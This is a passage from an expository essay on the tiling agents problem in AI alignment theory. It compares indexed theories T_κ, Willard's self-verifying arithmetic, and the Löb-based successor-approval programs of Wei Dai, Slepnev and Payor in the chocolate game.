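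It also removes the gap between "κ steps" and "for ever". The models include one for each ordinary value of κ, so what seemed to be a belief about a single number becomes a requirement that covers all those values.

On this reading, Weaver's relaxed rule makes sense. If the agent wants "safe in every model", then a proof that T_κ proves the valve safe to open proves what the agent wants. It has no reason to wait for a proof of the weaker-sounding statement that the valve is safe up to t+κ.

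However, this reading has a drawback as an account of what the agent wants. T_κ has nonstandard models in which an extra number counts as the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1. Nobody thinks the real world is like this. An agent that cares about such models will reject a program that would do harm only in them, as AIK rejected Quirrell's search for a contradiction in PA(2).

The agent's goals would also depend on its axioms. Adding a true axiom to the base theory removes some models and makes more actions acceptable. On this reading, the agent's goals have then become less demanding, whereas we would normally say that it had learned something. An agent that cares about every model of its present theory would have a reason to reject a successor that knows more mathematics. The reading also has little to do with κ, since it fits any agent that acts only on proofs in a theory of this kind. It correctly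 describes what a T_κ agent does but doesn't explain what the agent should believe.

### Willard's theories that prove their own consistency

For comparison, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point to theories that prove their own consistency outright. Dan Willard's *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) avoids Gödel's theorem by giving up some arithmetic. Willard's theories describe numbers using subtraction and division, and do not prove that any two numbers have a product. Some also do not prove that any two numbers have a sum, and one does not even prove that every number has a successor. They can still prove every PA theorem of the form "every number passes a certain check", once Willard has rewritten the check using subtraction, division and similar operations that never produce a number larger than their inputs.

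Willard wanted to explain how human beings find the energy and desire to prove theorems if no reasonable theory can be confident of its own consistency. His partial answer is that a thinker may assume that what he proves is valid for all numbers of reasonable size. He calls such numbers tangible and turns the answer into an axiom: if the theory proves a sentence and x is tangible, then the sentence holds when each "for every number" in it covers only the numbers up to x. In the version for the theory without successors, x is tangible if some number exceeds it by at least two.

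Willard's theory closely resembles T_κ. T_κ cannot rule out that κ is 0, and Willard's theory cannot rule out that there is a largest number. Each theory trusts its own theorems only up to a point just short of a limit that it has to leave open. The restriction is necessary in both cases, since Willard shows that a version of Löb's theorem forbids the unrestricted schema even in these weak theories.

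Willard's theory and T_κ differ in what an agent can do with the trust it has. For any particular number, such as 1,000,000, Willard's theory can prove that the number is tangible. Suppose an agent with this theory sees "the valve causes no disaster at any time" on the display of a prover that uses the same theory. It can conclude that there will be no disaster up to time 1,000,000, which includes the present moment. A T_κ agent can plan with all of PA, which Willard's agent lacks, but it cannot prove even that κ is above 0, so it learns nothing definite from the display alone about the moment the valve opens.

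## Approving copies without an index

A T_κ agent can approve its own copies, but only by using a number about which it knows almost nothing. Others have looked for programs that don't need the number, working in Quirrell's game or a simpler version of it. Each of their programs refers to its own source code in the test it applies to successors.

### Wei Dai's program

The simplest program of this kind accepts exact copies of itself and rejects everything else. It is safe, but it would reject a version of itself with a single bug fixed. In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai posted a more tolerant program. It has a setting n. When Quirrell shows it a program p, it searches an enormous number of theorems of PA(n) and doubles down if one of them amounts to this:

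p never self-destructs, and if p accepts a program, Wei Dai's program would accept it too, at some setting m.

At setting 3, Wei Dai's program accepts itself at setting 4, which uses a stronger theory and searches further. PA(3) can prove from the code that the new version never self-destructs, and that anything the new version accepts is also accepted by Wei Dai's program at some setting, namely 4. This proof doesn't require trust in PA(4), because it never concludes that a statement is true just because PA(4) proves it. Unlike AI(7), which could only accept agents lower in the tower, Wei Dai's program can accept higher ones.

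An observer who trusts the whole tower can see that the program is safe. If the program accepts p, then p never self-destructs, and any program q that p accepts would pass the same test at some setting. So q never self-destructs either, and the same holds for every later program in the chain.

A commenter asked what the settings contribute, since a single trustworthy theory would be enough. Wei Dai agreed that they perhaps give only "an illusion of self-improvement". From here on, "Wei Dai's program" therefore means the version that uses only PA and searches without limit. It accepts p exactly when PA proves that p never self-destructs and that Wei Dai's program would accept everything p accepts.

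Löb's theorem now helps the agent. Let C be the simple program that accepts only its exact copies. Wei Dai's program accepts C if PA proves that it would accept everything C accepts. Since C accepts only C, Wei Dai's program accepts C exactly when PA proves that it does. Like Henkin's formula, the sentence "Wei Dai's program accepts C" expresses its own provability, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem. One commenter noticed that Wei Dai's program therefore accepts C.

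### One rule for successors and another for everything else

Wei Dai doubted that the approach would solve the real problem, and asked which part of that problem the game leaves out. Yudkowsky answered that in reality there is no sharp line between replacing oneself and acting on the world. Suppose an agent runs a factory. Before it lights a furnace, it asks whether anything will burn down. Before it installs new software on itself, it asks whether the new version accepts only what it would accept. If it assembles a second computer with the same software, it is not replacing itself, so it has to ask whether anything will burn down. To conclude that nothing will, it must rely on the new computer's proofs, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle again.

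Yudkowsky called this boundary arbitrary and added that such an agent cannot judge actions simply by their predicted consequences. He still thought the approach worth exploring. The objection also applies to Fallenstein's AIK, because doubling down is a special move in the game. It does not apply to the T_κ agents.

Wei Dai replied that updateless decision theory might already avoid the problem. An agent following this theory chooses one policy for all its copies, so it doesn't have to prove separately that a copy will behave. Yudkowsky answered that this works when the parent knows exactly what its child will do, which rules out a smarter child.

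Another participant disputed this with a variant of the game in which Quirrell encrypts each new program. Breaking the encryption takes longer every round, and the time limit rises to match, so the first program cannot work out what most of its successors will do. But a program that accepts its own copies still succeeds if it decrypts each offer first. This is a good answer to the point about foresight, but it does not address the double standard. Someone who suggested a simpler program for the same variant admitted they no longer understood Yudkowsky's objection.

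Fallenstein had a different doubt, but wasn't very confident in it. Requiring that a successor do nothing the agent wouldn't do seems limiting if the agent wants a successor better than itself. Fallenstein also thought that a sequence of such programs might still approach an ideal expected utility maximiser.

### A successor that is no closer to losing

Vladimir Slepnev introduced the chocolate game, which Payor later adapted, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A program wins Slepnev's game if it and all its later successors take the chocolate, and Payor calls such programs good. The programs can consult an oracle for provability in PA, so the length of a search doesn't matter.

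Slepnev starts with three winners. The first accepts no successors, which is too restrictive. The second accepts only exact copies of itself, so it depends too much on details of the code. The third accepts any program that PA proves to be a winner, but it rejects itself.

He compares them to strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes FairBot, a further strategy that is available when the players are programs that can read each other's code. FairBot cooperates with a program that provably cooperates with it. Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with itself, even though this looks circular.

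Slepnev's first attempt to carry this over was to accept Y if PA proves "if I am a winner, then Y is a winner". A commenter on Fallenstein's post had tried the same rule in 2012 and given up because he could not prove it safe. It isn't. Let R be a program that refuses chocolate:

1. Suppose PA proves that Slepnev's program accepts R. Then PA also proves that Slepnev's program is a loser.
2. PA therefore proves "if Slepnev's program is a winner, then R is a winner", because the condition is false.
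3. By its rule, Slepnev's program accepts R.

If PA proves that the program accepts R, then the program accepts R. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the program accepts R. The program therefore accepts R and loses.

The rule that works counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. Slepnev's program takes the chocolate, and accepts Y exactly when PA proves:

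for every n, if Slepnev's program can't lose within n steps, then Y can't lose within n steps.

To show that this program wins, Slepnev starts from its code, which guarantees that it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no Y that it accepts can lose in one step either, so the program can't lose within two steps. Then Y can't lose within two steps, so the program can't lose within three, and so on for any number of steps.

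The program accepts an exact copy of itself because the sentence then reduces to the tautology that if it can't lose within n steps, it can't lose within n steps. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. Slepnev says that it also accepts modified versions of itself, but doesn't give the argument. Löb's theorem provides one for a version that has different code but applies the same rule to itself. If PA proves that the two versions are equally far from losing, then they accept the same successors, so they are in fact equally far from losing. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they are equally far from losing, and each accepts the other.

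Slepnev's proof uses only arithmetic and trust in PA, so PA(1) can carry it out, but PA can't. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and Slepnev's program would accept R. A PA proof that the program can't lose within two steps would therefore also prove that PA is consistent. The program can prove only that its successor will take the chocolate and is as safe as the program itself, not how safe that is.

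In *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), Slepnev infers from the result that an agent has to rely on a program too complex for it to understand fully, whether it is cooperating with a stranger or approving a successor. He concludes that a good theory of cooperation would also be a theory of self-modification, and that self-modification isn't a special case of maximising utility. As a commenter pointed out, the two situations differ because a stranger can show false source code, while an agent that builds its successor can inspect the actual code. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport pursue the approach Slepnev doubted and sketch basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

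### A proof that there will be a proof

Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* changes what the agent has to prove. Payor's first program, described earlier, rejects its own copy because a consistent theory T cannot prove that the program is good. Payor thinks the mistake is to use one proof of fixed length to justify trusting all future proofs, however long. The agent could instead prove that whenever there is a new successor, there will be a proof about it.

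A program is *backed* if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is backed. The diagonal lemma allows this definition because it refers to itself only inside a statement about what T proves. Payor's new program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is backed.

To accept its own copy, the program needs a proof that the copy is backed. The copy takes the chocolate, and it accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor is backed. Both facts are provable in T from the code. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the argument never infers that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it.

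Löb's theorem is useful for showing that the new condition isn't too strict. Payor uses it to argue that every program T proves good is also one that T proves backed:

1. Suppose T proves that X is good. Then T proves that X takes the chocolate and that, for every Y that X accepts, T proves Y good.
2. Suppose T also proves the claim in question, that programs it proves good are programs it proves backed. Then T proves that, for every Y that X accepts, T proves Y backed. So T proves X backed.
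3. The claim therefore holds if T proves it. T can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the claim.

Step 1 requires that whenever X accepts Y, T can prove that X accepts Y. This is true of programs that accept a successor only after finding a proof, but not of every program that can consult an oracle.

A commenter suspected that the program would trust copies but not variants, because more than one property might fit the definition of "backed". The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that, by Löb's theorem, T proves all such properties equivalent.

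The change is Wei Dai's rule in different words, although Payor wondered whether it was just a form of self-reference like the earlier programs. Payor's program accepts Y exactly when T proves Y backed, so "X is backed" means that X takes the chocolate and that Payor's program would accept everything X accepts. Wei Dai had sent Slepnev this rule for the chocolate game in 2017. Payor credits the idea to Giles, another commenter on Fallenstein's 2012 post, who described it as a list of conditions: p doesn't self-destruct at the start, PA proves that it doesn't self-destruct after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it doesn't after two steps, and so on. One person who replied at the time suspected a connection with Wei Dai's program.

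Giles's list shows that the parent has a proof that its successor will take the chocolate. The parent knows only that T proves that the successor's successor will take it, and each further generation adds another "T proves that". An observer who trusts T can remove these layers one at a time and conclude that the whole line is safe, but the parent cannot remove any of them.

### What the index adds

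To compare these programs with an indexed agent, suppose that an agent in the chocolate game accepts Y if T_κ, with PA as its base theory, proves that Y can't lose within κ steps. This agent accepts everything that Slepnev's program accepts. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show. If κ is above 0, T_κ has the strength of PA(1), which proves that Slepnev's program never loses. So any Y that is at least as safe as Slepnev's program can't lose either.

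The indexed agent also accepts more successors than Slepnev's program or Wei Dai's. One example is CHECK(0), a program that uses an oracle to check whether PA is consistent, takes the chocolate if it is, and accepts no successors. The indexed agent accepts CHECK(0) because T_κ proves that PA is consistent if κ is above 0. The other two programs reject it because they would need a PA proof that PA is consistent.

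Now let HOST be a program that takes the chocolate and always accepts CHECK(0). HOST loses only if PA is inconsistent, and in that case Slepnev's program also loses within two steps. PA can prove this, so Slepnev's program accepts HOST, even though HOST accepts CHECK(0), which Slepnev's program would reject. This removes the restriction that worried Fallenstein. Wei Dai's program still has that restriction and rejects HOST. HOST is therefore one solution to a puzzle Slepnev left for readers, which was to find a program that his rule accepts and Wei Dai's doesn't. Slepnev had found such a program but withheld it.

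Slepnev's program reaches its limit one level higher. CHECK(1) works like CHECK(0) but with PA(1). To accept a program that always accepts CHECK(1), Slepnev's program would need a PA proof that Slepnev's program itself loses within two steps if PA(1) is inconsistent. Since PA(1) proves that Slepnev's program never loses, PA(1) would then prove its own consistency. The indexed agent avoids this problem because the danger arises only if κ is at least 2, in which case T_κ proves that PA(1) is consistent.

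Payor's own example of a successor that the new program wrongly rejects is one that accepts a program once it has a proof that a proof of the program's goodness exists, much as an agent might rely on another prover's display. To accept this successor, Payor's program would have to prove that whenever T proves that T proves something, T proves it, but Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. Slepnev's program accepts the successor, at least if programs can use oracles. Suppose PA proves that PA proves Y good, and consider a program that takes the chocolate only if PA proves Y good. PA proves that this program takes the chocolate, so Slepnev's program accepts it. If Slepnev's program can't lose within two steps, the program it accepted really does take the chocolate, so PA proves Y good.

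| Program offered | Wei Dai and Payor | Slepnev | Agent with index κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the agent | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| HOST, which always accepts CHECK(0) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| A program that relies on second-hand proofs | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| CHECK(0) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| A program that always accepts CHECK(1) | rejects | rejects | accepts |

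The index lets the agent use more mathematics to reason about more distant dangers, since a disaster in step 51 matters only if κ is at least 51. But it also requires more trust from the designers. The indexed agent will accept a sequence of programs in which the fifty-first is CHECK(50), so it is safe only if PA(50) and every other level of the tower are consistent. Slepnev's program is safe if PA is sound. Designers who don't need their agent to accept programs like CHECK(1) may reasonably prefer Slepnev's program.

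The index also lets the parent state its conclusion as a claim about the world, that no disaster happens up to time t+κ. An agent can apply this test to a furnace as well as to a successor. The programs without an index take the chocolate because a line of code makes them take it, and they use proofs only to judge successors, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to all of them. Payor expects the change to work in any standard version of the problem but calls it brittle, because it relies on another proof search happening at exactly the right point. Outside the game, an agent using this rule would have to identify which machines around it search for proofs before they act, and judge those machines differently from everything else.
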